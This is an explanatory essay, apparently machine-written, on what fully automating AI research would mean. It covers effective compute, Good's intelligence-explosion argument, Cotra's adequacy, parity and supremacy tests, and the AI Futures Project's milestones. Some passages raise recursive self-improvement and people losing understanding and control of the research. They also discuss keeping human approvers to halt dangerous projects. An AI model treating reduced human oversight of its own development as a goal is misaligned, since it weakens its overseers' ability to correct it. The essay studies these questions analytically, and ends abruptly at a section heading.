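# Fully automated AI research and AI systems as good as the best human researchers

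## How AI research is done and why automating it matters

AI research is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper. It includes inventing training methods, collecting data, writing software that keeps thousands of chips working at once, and testing the resulting systems. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work. AI systems now do a good part of it, and the leading companies plan to automate much more. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Full automation would mean that AI systems could continue the research with little or no loss if every human researcher left.

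Automating AI research differs from automating, say, accountancy because AI systems are both the product of the work and the workers. A better AI system can do more AI research, and more research yields a better AI system. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Some use the term only when no human takes part, as in the November 2026 *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

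Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think automating AI research could compress years of advances into months or less. Medical cures might then arrive years or decades earlier. The dangers would also arrive earlier, and Toner and colleagues add that people would understand and control less of the research and have less time to react to its results. Other observers consider this automation mundane and see an AI coding assistant as one more tool, like the spreadsheet that replaced paper. Judging between these views requires knowing what researchers at an AI company do all day and what resources they use.

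### The research cycle

Suppose a team at an AI company wonders whether the company's next model would reason better if its training text included more worked mathematics. The team must first decide whether to study this question, since the same people and chips could be used for something else. It then designs an experiment to train several small models that differ only in the share of worked mathematics in their training text, and chooses in advance which tests it will use to compare them. Engineers write the code that prepares the data and trains the models. They then start the training runs and monitor them, because a run can crash or continue for days with a bug.

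Someone then has to interpret the results. The models trained on more mathematics may do better at mathematics and slightly worse at everything else. The gain may also shrink as the models get larger, which would be a problem because the final model will be far larger still. Finally, the company decides whether to include the change in its next large training run, alongside changes that other teams have tested separately and that may not work well together. A small experiment that fails wastes little time. A training run at the frontier, meaning one for a model that should rank among the best in the world, can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note, so a bad choice at this stage takes a long time to correct.

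Companies divide the work between two kinds of staff, though the jobs overlap. According to Toner and colleagues, research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, rank ideas, allocate computing power and try to explain unexpected results. Research engineers write and debug code, manage the runs, look for efficiency gains, and build datasets and simulated environments. Toner and colleagues also draw on a small interview study that sorted the work into six categories. They assign creating hypotheses and designing experiments to the scientists, running experiments and analysing results to the engineers, and communicating and studying others' work to both.

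The fit is not perfect. Analysis is assigned to engineers here, although interpreting surprising results was described above as a scientist's task. This matters for automation because "analysis" covers both plotting a set of scores and working out why they came out wrong, and a system might be excellent at the first and poor at the second. The six categories also leave out work that an organisation has to do, such as raising money, hiring people and renting or buying hardware.

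AI systems have so far contributed mostly to the engineering side of AI research. According to AISI, they write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

A small version of the research cycle can run without a person. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data, writes a paper and reviews it. It can start from code templates that people wrote for a particular topic, or search more widely without them. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, but the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, so the bar was not high. The AI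 Scientist's cycle ends with a manuscript, whereas a company's ends with committing to a large training run whose outcome is uncertain. A workshop reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a system could make that decision well.

### What the research uses up

Each turn of the cycle consumes four things: people's labour, computing power for experiments, data and elapsed time.

Labour is the smallest of these in number. Chan and colleagues estimate that research staff at the frontier companies number in the thousands. Companies divide their computing power, or "compute", among several uses. Some of it trains the final model, some runs finished models for customers and staff, and some, called experiment compute, is used by researchers to test ideas. It is unclear how much experiment compute researchers need as models grow. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at a scale thousands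 of times larger, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models and may get better at it.

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that, after 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of AI progress. Developers have partly got round the shortage in mathematics and programming, where a model can attempt problems, have a program check its answers, and learn from the attempts that succeed. It is harder to see how to do this where checking an answer means waiting for a cell culture to grow. Adding researchers also cannot remove all delays, because if the design of one experiment depends on the result of another, the two cannot be run at the same time.

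Automation affects these four inputs very unevenly. It multiplies labour, but it adds no chips and does not by itself shorten a three-month training run. How far labour could grow depends on the difference between training a model and running it. A model is a very large collection of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers, using enormous amounts of data, until the outputs are good. Running the model, which specialists call inference, uses the numbers without changing them to answer a question or carry out a task. A company trains a given model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas each new human researcher takes some twenty-five years to raise and educate.

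Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at research and cost about as much to run as present systems, a single frontier developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. To indicate how this might affect the pace of research, they argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. That seems right, since chips would sit idle without enough researchers to use them. But increasing the number of researchers tenfold may not speed up progress to the same degree, because they might have to wait for chips.

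### Software progress, hardware progress and effective compute

AI systems improve through progress in hardware and software. Hardware progress means better chips and more of them. Software progress, as Chan and colleagues broadly define it, covers everything else: better algorithms, data and code, and better-run research. Toner and colleagues also count chip design as AI research to the extent that it improves AI. The case for a sudden acceleration rests chiefly on software because better chips require manufacturing and construction that take years, while a company can use a better model in its own research almost as soon as the model exists. Many authors therefore ask what would happen if software improved while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed.

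Researchers usually compare the two routes using a common unit called effective compute, which is the compute used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training software. Efficiency is measured relative to a starting date. If new methods reach the same performance with half the compute, software efficiency has doubled.

Suppose a company trains a model in January with 100 units of compute. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. By October, after two doublings, 25 units would achieve what 100 did in January. If the company uses 100 units again, its effective compute is 100 × 4 = 400, measured in January's units. If it has also doubled its chips and uses 200 units, its effective compute is 200 × 4 = 800, an eightfold gain, with a factor of two from hardware and a factor of four from software. At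 this rate, a company that bought no chips for eighteen months would have sixteen times the effective compute it started with.

The unit is convenient but rather crude. In practice, as Toner and colleagues explain, companies measure the compute needed to reach a fixed training loss, which is a model's average error on the data it learns from. This measure may barely reflect a new kind of ability. The multiplier also depends on scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains over older designs at high levels of compute but fairly small ones at low levels. Hardware growth over the same period may therefore have enlarged some of what looks like software progress, so the sixteenfold figure for a company with frozen hardware could be too high.

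Effective compute concerns training, but running models has also become cheaper. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of the fall. More efficient training gives a company a more capable automated researcher for the same money, while more efficient running lets it run more copies of the automated researchers it already has.

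### Good's argument and where it starts

The idea that this could get out of hand is older than the industry. The statistician I. J. Good, a contemporary of Alan Turing, set it out in 1965 in a few sentences that nearly every later author quotes. Laid out in steps, the reasoning of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
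2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any human could.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on down the line.
5. There would therefore be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*).

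The third step follows from the first two because Good's definition already includes the superiority. The argument depends mainly on the fourth step, which Good did not spell out. Chalmers (2010) did so in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's reconstruction of the argument, and called the underlying assumption the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers noted that this could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if greater intelligence does not bring greater skill at design, or if returns diminish. For example, a gain of 10 percent in one generation might be followed by gains of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, halving each time. Every machine would still design a better one, but the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent, so an explosion also depends on how large the improvements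 are.

Thorstad (2024) presses this point hardest in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In most fields, good ideas become harder to find as research goes on. Chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry used vastly more labour and money, while its research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts sustained acceleration needs strong evidence that AI will be different. That demand is fair, and data on AI research can in principle meet it. Chan and colleagues think the limited data so far favour acceleration, with a good deal of uncertainty.

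Good's argument also leaves out how a machine that surpasses everyone at everything would come about, since it starts with one that already exists. Chalmers had to add the earlier stages, first a system at human level and then one beyond the most intelligent human. Today's debate starts with a less capable and more specialized system, one that equals the best human researchers at AI research.

From that starting point, Good's third step no longer follows. A system that only equals the best human designers cannot, by talent alone, design anything better than they can. Any acceleration has to come from the number of copies, their speed, their low cost, or the fact that they never leave for a competitor. The first stage of the modern argument is therefore about quantity, and the four inputs, which Good does not mention in his few sentences, become central to it. This stage involves a million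 copies of an excellent researcher rather than one mind that no human can follow, and those copies need a great many chips.

Good defined his machine as superior at everything, but a system that excels at AI research might be ordinary at biology or diplomacy. Chalmers saw this difficulty and restated the argument in terms of two capacities, one that can be used to increase itself and another that people care about. The second grows along with the first only if the two are linked closely enough, and whether they are is an empirical question.

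Chalmers also noted that the loop could in principle begin below human level, with a system that is mediocre overall but can improve itself or design better successors. This was a minor point in his 2010 argument. It now resembles ordinary practice at AI companies, except that people are still involved, so it is no longer obvious when the loop should be said to have begun.

Three questions remain. The first is what AI systems would have to be able to do before a company could do without its human researchers and lose little or nothing. The second is how close the systems of late 2026 are to that threshold. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), an assessment from the research organisation Epoch AI, still lists the ability to carry out a research project from beginning to end as an obvious gap. The third is whether, if AI systems do cross the threshold, progress would speed up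 a little, speed up and then stall for lack of chips or ideas, or keep accelerating until it produced something like the machine Good described.

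## What counts as full automation

Forecasts of when AI companies will fully automate their research depend heavily on what the forecaster means by "fully automate". Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argued in a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord lists fourteen common forecasting mistakes in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, including using the same words for very different things.

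Some definitions of full automation depend on how much of the work AI does, and others on whether AI could take over any researcher's job. Still others depend on whether people take part at all, or on what would happen to progress if they left. A company can meet one definition and still be far from meeting another.

### Shares of tasks and replaceable workers

The obvious measure of automation is the share of research tasks that AI systems carry out, with full automation at 100 percent. Toner and colleagues use "automation" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research, and "full automation" for the point at which AI systems drive the entire process. For cases in between, they do not cleanly separate helping researchers from replacing them, because real projects mix the two in complicated ways.

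The share of tasks done by AI is an appealing measure mainly because it is fairly easy to calculate, but it depends on what counts as one task. Suppose a researcher spends a morning choosing which of five ideas to test. AI agents then write the code, launch forty training runs and plot the results. By number of tasks, the agents did nearly everything, but the researcher's choice determined what the agents worked on. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reports a similar division of work at OpenAI. According to an employee, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments and people directing them.

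The list of tasks can also grow. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. AI might then do 95 percent of the tasks on a list from two years ago but only 60 percent of the tasks that matter now. The share of tasks automated on the old list would approach 100 percent while people remained central to the research.

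Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, instead define the threshold by whether AI can replace human workers. They imagine AI systems that can automate every task in AI research, and so can replace any remote research worker at a company advancing the state of the art. They call these systems ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". The word "remote" limits the requirement to work a person could do through a computer, so a system need not be able to replace failed chips in a data centre. The definition also accounts for the expanding pie of tasks, because the system must be able to replace any remote worker hired to do a new kind of task.

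This standard is demanding because a system that did nineteen out of twenty research jobs superbly but was very bad at the twentieth would fail it. Milestones tied to a single role are less demanding. An automated coder, for example, only has to be worth more to a company than its human software engineers.

The word "any" is also ambiguous, because a system could be able to replace any one worker but not all of them at once. An AI system that makes subtle mistakes does little harm if its human colleagues catch them. If copies of the same model replace all those colleagues, every copy may miss the same mistake. Eth and Davidson evidently mean the whole workforce, since they describe systems that handle the entire cycle from research questions to refined models.

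Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) use the term ASARA much more loosely than Eth and Davidson. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They quote Eth's definition, but told interviewees that ASARA meant systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. They chose the broader wording to avoid leading people towards one scenario, which is reasonable in an interview, but the coding assistants of 2025 arguably met it already. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models for internal use. That finding may concern much weaker systems than Eth and Davidson had in mind, so it can't be taken as a forecast about full replacement.

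### Research with no human involved

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses the phrase "no-human-involved AI R&D" in *Automating AI Research*. He first explains it as an AI system powerful enough that it could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. He later describes the milestone as a frontier model that can autonomously train a successor version of itself.

The two wordings are similar, but "building" a successor suggests working out how to make a better model, while "training" one could mean following a known recipe with more data and chips. A model could train a successor this way without coming up with any new ideas.

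Clark thinks this gap matters less than it might seem. He says AI advances mostly when people scale up a system that works, fix what breaks and scale up again, and that ideas as important as the transformer are rare. He thinks AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but is unsure how much of the more creative research it can do. He argues that even rather uncreative systems could improve themselves, though more slowly than systems with original ideas.

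Clark's definition sets no minimum speed, although it matters how much more slowly the work would go. It also doesn't fully settle how large the model must be. Clark expects a proof of concept below the frontier to come first, because frontier models cost far more and depend on the hard work of many people. If a small model trained a slightly better small model without human involvement, very little would change at a leading company. Clark's second wording excludes this case by specifying a frontier model.

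Both wordings also describe what a system can do. A company could own such a system and still employ all its researchers, either because they improve the results or because nobody has tried working without them. Ord's list of mistakes includes forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will", and a date for Clark's milestone is a forecast of when full automation could happen.

### Taking the humans away

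In her predictions for 2026, also on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a test based on the leading AI company. If it fired all its technical staff and its technical progress on relevant benchmarks slowed by less than 25 percent, AI research would be fully automated, or nearly so. She called the 25 percent figure "pretty arbitrary".

She still pictures people working at such a company. Human researchers would set broad goals, such as finding training methods that learn from less data, and teams of thousands of AI agents would run dozens of experiments in pursuit of each goal. This is consistent with the test because the firing of all staff in the test is hypothetical. If progress would fall from 100 to 75 without the staff, keeping them raises it from 75 to 100, a gain of a third. A leading company would happily pay a few thousand salaries for that, so a company that only just passed the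 test would have good reason not to fire anyone.

In her later post, Cotra placed this test on a longer scale, which she explained with farming. Farm machinery has raised output enormously, but if people stopped farming, the tractors would stand in the fields and the harvest would be zero. In every major sector of the economy, removing the humans has always cost 100 percent of output. Cotra distinguishes three points at which this would change:

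- **Adequacy** is the first time that removing the humans costs less than 100 percent. The machines can make some progress alone, however little.
- **Parity** is the first time that removing the AI systems slows progress more than removing all the humans.
- **Supremacy** is the first time that removing the humans increases output. Chess has reached this point, since a human partner adds nothing to a modern chess program and costs money to feed.

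Let T be the rate of progress with people and AI together, A the rate with AI alone, and H the rate with people alone. Adequacy means A > 0, parity means A > H, and supremacy means A > T. Cotra's earlier test requires A > 0.75 × T.

Suppose company X progresses at a rate of 100. Without its people, the rate would fall 20 percent to 80, and without its AI it would fall 70 percent to 30. Company X has therefore passed parity and the 25 percent test. It has not reached supremacy, because its people still raise the rate from 80 to 100.

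At company Y, AI systems do 95 percent of the tasks, but research stops if the people leave, so the company has not even reached adequacy. The remaining 5 percent might consist of noticing when a promising result is really a bug, which the agents would otherwise build on for months.

| | Condition | Company X (T = 100, A = 80, H = 30) | Company Y (T = 100, A = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | A > 0 | yes | no |
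| Parity | A > H | yes | no |
| 25 percent test | A > 0.75 × T | yes | no |
| Supremacy | A > T | no | no |

The output lost by removing people and the output lost by removing machines need not add up to 100 percent, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra points out that farms without machinery would probably lose well over 90 percent of their yield, while farms without people would lose all of it.

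She describes her 25 percent test as somewhat beyond parity. That is likely in practice, but the definitions do not guarantee it. A company where AI alone could manage 80 and people alone 90 would pass the test without having reached parity. A company with A = 10 and H = 5 is at parity, although it would lose 90 percent of its progress without its people. Parity also depends on staffing. A company could lower H by dismissing half its researchers, and might then reach parity without any improvement in its AI. The ratio of A to T is a better guide than parity to whether a company could do without its researchers.

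When she wrote, Cotra thought AI research had probably not yet reached adequacy. She expected that if AI agents replaced all the researchers, the agents would get badly stuck and progress would halt within weeks. But she would not have been "totally shocked" to learn that AI research had already reached that milestone.

All of this concerns only research. Cotra treats making chips, building chip factories and generating power as a separate sector, AI production, with its own milestones of adequacy, parity and supremacy. A company that had reached supremacy in research would still depend on many people for its hardware and electricity.

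### Hard cases

A company might have AI systems do all the research while people only approve the major decisions. Clark's phrase, read literally, excludes this company because humans are still involved. His explanation of the phrase may include it, because the AI systems might well be able to proceed alone. Its place in Cotra's stages depends on how the approvals affect the research. If the approvers agree to everything after a day's delay, removing them would speed up the research, so the company has reached supremacy even though people still approve its decisions. If they reject one large training run in ten, and most of the rejected runs would have wasted three months, removing them could slow the research considerably.

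The company might also keep its approvers for safety, so that they can stop a project that would advance AI quickly and dangerously. Cotra's stages measure only what people contribute to progress, so reaching supremacy would not be a reason to dismiss the approvers.

The definitions also differ on cost. Eth and Davidson's substitution standard covers ability but not cost, although they argue that companies could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Suppose this isn't true at first, and a company with 100 million dollars a month to spend on computing would need 60 million of it to run an AI workforce able to replace all its staff. Only 40 million would remain for experiments, and progress might fall by half. The company would then fail the 25 percent test even though its AI systems could do every job.

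This situation would probably not last. If the price of running a model fell ninefold in a year, the slowest rate that Chan and colleagues cite, the same workforce would cost less than $7 million a month. The company might then pass the test even though its AI systems were no more capable than before.

Some AI systems might make progress without humans, but very slowly. Cotra wonders whether tens of thousands of present-day agents, writing "huge piles of horrendous slop code", might slightly advance the frontier over several years. That would count as adequacy. It might also satisfy Clark's definition, if the agents eventually trained a model better than themselves. But at 1 percent of the present pace, one year's progress would take a century. A definition of full automation that includes systems this slow is too weak for most purposes, including arguments about an intelligence explosion.

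The reverse can happen too. AI systems might continue at 90 percent of the old rate for a month, working through ideas that the departed researchers left behind, and then run out of ideas. Cotra's 25 percent test does not specify how long to measure the slowdown. Since she expected agents to get stuck within weeks, a trial lasting a few days would have overstated their ability. Several months seems a more sensible minimum, because a single frontier training run can take that long.

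Full automation is hardest to judge at a company that never tries to do research without people. Cotra notes that no company would hand its research over to AI systems when they first become adequate, because it would sacrifice nearly all of its progress. Even once the systems match human researchers, the company has no reason to remove the people. Employment figures may not help much, because, as Toner and colleagues observe, companies could sideline their researchers well before hiring and firing patterns change. A company could withdraw people from one project for six months and compare it with a similar project that keeps them. This test would probably make the AI look more independent than it is, since the agents could borrow ideas and bug fixes from human teams on other projects.

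A lesser threshold may already have passed unnoticed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models that Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from them were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could not say more than "plausible" even with extensive private data. Outsiders trying to determine when AI reached adequacy or parity would have less evidence.

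### Large speed-ups and recursive self-improvement

A company can do research much faster with AI and still depend completely on its people. Suppose company Y's tasks are done one after another, and each took the same amount of time before AI. AI now does 95 percent of them almost instantly, and people do the other 5 percent at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes about 5, so research is about twenty times faster, but it would still stop if the people left.

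The best recent evidence of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to AP's summary (2026), it found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, with AI probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Suppose AI were responsible for all of it, and losing AI would return the company to its old pace. If the rate had doubled and T is 100, H would be 50. The difference is how much Anthropic would lose without its AI, but full automation depends on A, the rate at which the AI would progress alone, and these figures don't measure that.

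AI research could in principle be fully automated without speeding up. If an AI workforce exactly matched the staff it replaced in skill, speed and number, the company would advance at the same rate as before. The company could presumably run more copies of the AI before long, if it had the chips.

"Recursive self-improvement" causes more confusion because its two common uses differ so much. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term to everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, whether a system modifies its own files or builds a new system. Ord also includes cases where the gains only multiply the speed of progress or quickly fizzle out. By this usage, a company whose engineers use AI to write training code is already engaged in recursive self-improvement, as is company Y.

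Scribner uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance", which is also the narrower sense in AISI's primer. Company Y clearly doesn't meet this standard. Scribner writes that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI describe their training processes as increasingly automated and close to recursive self-improvement. This makes sense only under the narrower meaning, because on Ord's usage they passed that point some time ago.

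Neither usage implies that progress will keep accelerating. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap on self-improving systems, cautions that even if a system is shown to get better at improving AI over a limited number of generations, sustained acceleration need not follow. Eth and Davidson similarly treat a software intelligence explosion as a separate event that may or may not follow the arrival of ASARA.

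## What "as good as the best human researchers" means

Forecasters often place the end of human AI research at the point when AI systems are "as good as the best human researchers". This standard compares AI with a person instead of asking what a company would lose without its staff. The word "best" matters. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 interview, the chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research says that AI systems can already match people who are mediocre at machine-learning research, but that this is "not that helpful" because companies want researchers who are good at it.

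### Best of whom, and at what

The best researcher at a company may not be the best in the world, and the median researcher at a leading company is well above the median of the field. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) compare AI systems with the staff of one leading company. They guess that the company's median researcher has at least three, and possibly ten, times the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and drawing the right lessons from results. If the company's best researcher has four times the taste of its median researcher, then the best has 12 to 40 times the taste of the worldwide median.

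No one person is best at everything, either. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) notes that some people are good at coordinating large clusters of chips, some at research engineering and some at inventing algorithms. A system might equal the best inventor of algorithms, but a company staffed only with copies of it could struggle to keep a large training run going. Kokotajlo and Lifland deal with this by requiring the system to have broad enough expertise to also do the jobs of other top researchers with complementary skills.

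Kokotajlo and Lifland require this only "on average", and an average of speeds can overstate how much time the AI saves. Suppose a system does one day-long task 59 times as fast as the best human and another at the same speed as the human. Its average speed is 30 times the human's, but it finishes the two tasks only about twice as fast, in slightly more than a day instead of two. They probably intend something stricter, since they explain that the tasks should take the AI a thirtieth of the time.

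### The ladder of milestones

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has the most detailed set of definitions. It revised them in *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), eight months after *Takeoff Forecast*. The table gives both versions where they differ substantially. Compute figures are shares of the company's total unless otherwise noted.

| Milestone | What the system must be able to do | Speed, number of agents and compute |
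|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (April 2025) | Do the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coders | 30 times the top coder's speed; 30 times as many agents as human researchers; 5 percent of compute |
| Automated coder (December 2025) | Code as productively without people as the company's coders would without AI | 5 percent of compute |
| Superhuman AI researcher (April 2025) | Do the job of the best human AI researcher, and of other top researchers with complementary skills | As for the superhuman coder |
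| Superhuman AI researcher (December 2025) | Match the research taste the company's human researchers would have if each were as skilled as the best; also qualify as an automated coder | 1 percent of compute for research taste, 5 percent for coding |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the best researcher's lead over the median one | April: 30 times the speed and 30 times as many agents; December: the same compute as a superhuman AI researcher |
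| Top-expert-dominating AI | Be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Half of US AI compute must suffice for any 10 percent of the jobs in the formal test described below |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | No separate figure |

Both superhuman milestones of April 2025 require that a company with 1,000 human researchers be able to run 30,000 agents, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best human. Nominally, that equals 900,000 top researchers (30,000 × 30). The speed comparison covers only the work itself, not time spent waiting for experiments to finish. An agent may use several copies of the model at once, for example to make several attempts and keep the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat 200,000 copies running in 2027 as equivalent to 50,000 agents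 at 30 times human speed.

The requirement is based on the human researchers a company would have employed if nobody had automated any research. Otherwise, a company could lower it by firing people.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project dropped both factors of 30 from its definition of a superhuman AI researcher, which is now an AI that "can fully automate AI R&D, making all human researchers obsolete". In the formal version, the company with 1,000 researchers needs AI with the taste of 1,000 people, each as good as its best researcher. This requirement is nominally 900 times lower than before, so a forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher" made in April 2025 concerns a much more powerful workforce than one made in December. The name also fits less well, since the AI no longer has to surpass the best human at anything in particular.

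The automated coder is likewise a weaker version of the superhuman coder. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project describes it as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is Cotra's parity, applied to coding alone. Suppose a company's coding output is 100 with people and AI together, 35 with AI alone and 30 with people alone. The AI qualifies as an automated coder because it produces more alone than the people do, but the company would still lose 65 percent of its coding output if it fired its engineers.

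To qualify as a superhuman AI researcher, a system needs top-level taste and the ability to serve as an automated coder. Human engineers could still be useful to a company with such a system, which weakens the claim that a superhuman AI researcher makes all human researchers obsolete.

The upper milestones cover many other kinds of work. In the formal test for top-expert-dominating AI, the system gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, and must then be able to automate 95 percent of the remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. Read literally, a system could pass this test while being poor at AI research, because the few thousand people doing research at frontier companies hold far fewer than 5 percent of remote jobs. This seems unintended, since the short definition is "virtually all cognitive tasks".

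Superintelligence requires a larger lead over people, and the size of that lead depends on who counts as the median professional. In a profession that admits only very able people, the median is high and the best members may be only slightly above it. The AI Futures Project therefore uses the median that would result if everyone who took the SATs, the American college admission tests, had trained for the profession.

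### The ratio between the best and the median researcher

The definition of a superintelligent AI researcher depends on how much better the best human researcher is than the median one. The AI has to be twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, measured in ratios. If the best researcher's taste is worth 4 times the median's, the AI's taste must be worth 4 × 4 = 16 times the best researcher's, or 16 × 4 = 64 times the median's.

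Kokotajlo and Lifland's wording is slightly confusing. They ask for the AI's lead over the best researcher to be "2 doublings" larger than that researcher's lead over the median, and also twice as large on a logarithmic scale. These agree if the ratio of the best researcher to the median is 4. If it is 6.25, the first version puts the AI at 25 times the best researcher and the logarithmic version at 39 times. Their calculations square the ratio, so they evidently mean the logarithmic version.

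Their evidence for the ratio is thin. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in their company were as good as the best, compared with everyone being as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25 times overall and 3.25 times for the choice of experiments alone. In the 2026 update, Lifland raised his estimate of the ratio for research taste from 3.7 to 4, partly because of a forthcoming evaluation of this skill. Kokotajlo also uses 4, and a third author uses 4.35.

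Raising the ratio to a power quickly widens these differences. With a ratio of 3.25, a superintelligent AI researcher would have about 11 times the best researcher's taste and 34 times the median's. With a ratio of 6.25, it would have about 39 and 244 times as much. The survey also compared whole companies, which is not quite the same as comparing individuals. A hundred excellent researchers might all have the same good idea, while just one might improve the work of a hundred colleagues by setting their direction.

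Salary differences are rather weak evidence that researchers differ greatly in skill, though Kokotajlo and Lifland cite them as one reason to think so. According to Epoch AI, the most sought-after researchers earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues at frontier companies, and perhaps over a hundred times as much as an average postdoctoral researcher in AI. But Epoch AI also explains why a hundredfold difference in pay need not reflect a hundredfold difference in quality. If nearly a billion people use the same few models, even a slight improvement to one of them is worth a great deal, and hiring more people may not produce that improvement. Top researchers may also know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run.

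The December 2025 definition measures the gap in standard deviations, a unit for how far someone is from a group's average. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent AI researcher is nine above it. In a normal distribution, about one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the median, and about one in nine quintillion is more than nine above it. The AI Futures Project suggests imagining researchers drawn from parallel Earths. Using standard deviations makes the definition precise, but no one has ever observed a researcher nine standard deviations above the median. The claim that each further standard deviation would multiply the value of someone's research taste by the same amount is also an extrapolation.

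Even matching the best person is hard to test. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, each labelled with the one experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with these labels 77 percent of the time. A system that agreed as often would have judgement similar to experienced researchers'. But someone with exceptional taste might disagree with the labels in the cases where those researchers were wrong, and would score lower as a result.

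### A million median researchers against one exceptional one

Suppose a company can run a million copies of an AI system that is exactly as good as its median researcher. Even together, the copies do not count as a superhuman AI researcher under either definition, because none of them is as good as the best human researcher. They could still be more useful than one exceptional person, depending on what limits the company's progress.

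Epoch AI gives a simple example in which many median researchers would not match one superstar. A company can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher can draw useful insights from two of them, and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all end up with the same two insights. If median researchers are no better than the very good one, even a million of them would miss the third insight.

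The example assumes that researchers of equal skill find the same things. If they found different things, a large group could find everything the superstar would and more. Copies of one AI model have the same training and may well share the same blind spots, so Epoch AI's assumption seems to fit them better than it fits people. A company could try to vary the copies by giving them different instructions and information, though it is unclear how much this would help.

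The million copies could also do work that one person has no time for. They could check every experiment for bugs before it started, watch it as it ran and stop it once the answer was clear. They could work on theory and other problems that need few chips. Whether the missing insight matters more than all this depends on how many experiments the company can run. If it can run only ten at a time, choosing and interpreting them well is very valuable, but if each experiment needs little compute, a million competent workers can try more things.

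Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that making every researcher 30 times as fast would make software progress only about 7 times as fast, because each researcher would have a thirtieth as much compute for experiments per hour of work. They also guess that having 30 times as many researchers would multiply the rate of progress by a further 3, and that replacing an ordinary mix of researchers with people as good as the best would multiply it by about 2.5, which is nearly as much.

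The same guesses show why "900,000 top researchers" is only a nominal figure. The factors of 30 for speed and number multiply to 900, but their estimated effects on progress multiply to only 7 × 3 = 21. Kokotajlo and Lifland then reduce this figure by somewhere between 5 percent and about three-quarters, because copies are less diverse than people. They call the size of this reduction a wild guess, and most of the other numbers are not much firmer. It still seems right that progress would rise by less than the nominal factor, because neither speed nor copies add any chips.

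### Uneven, slow and expensive systems

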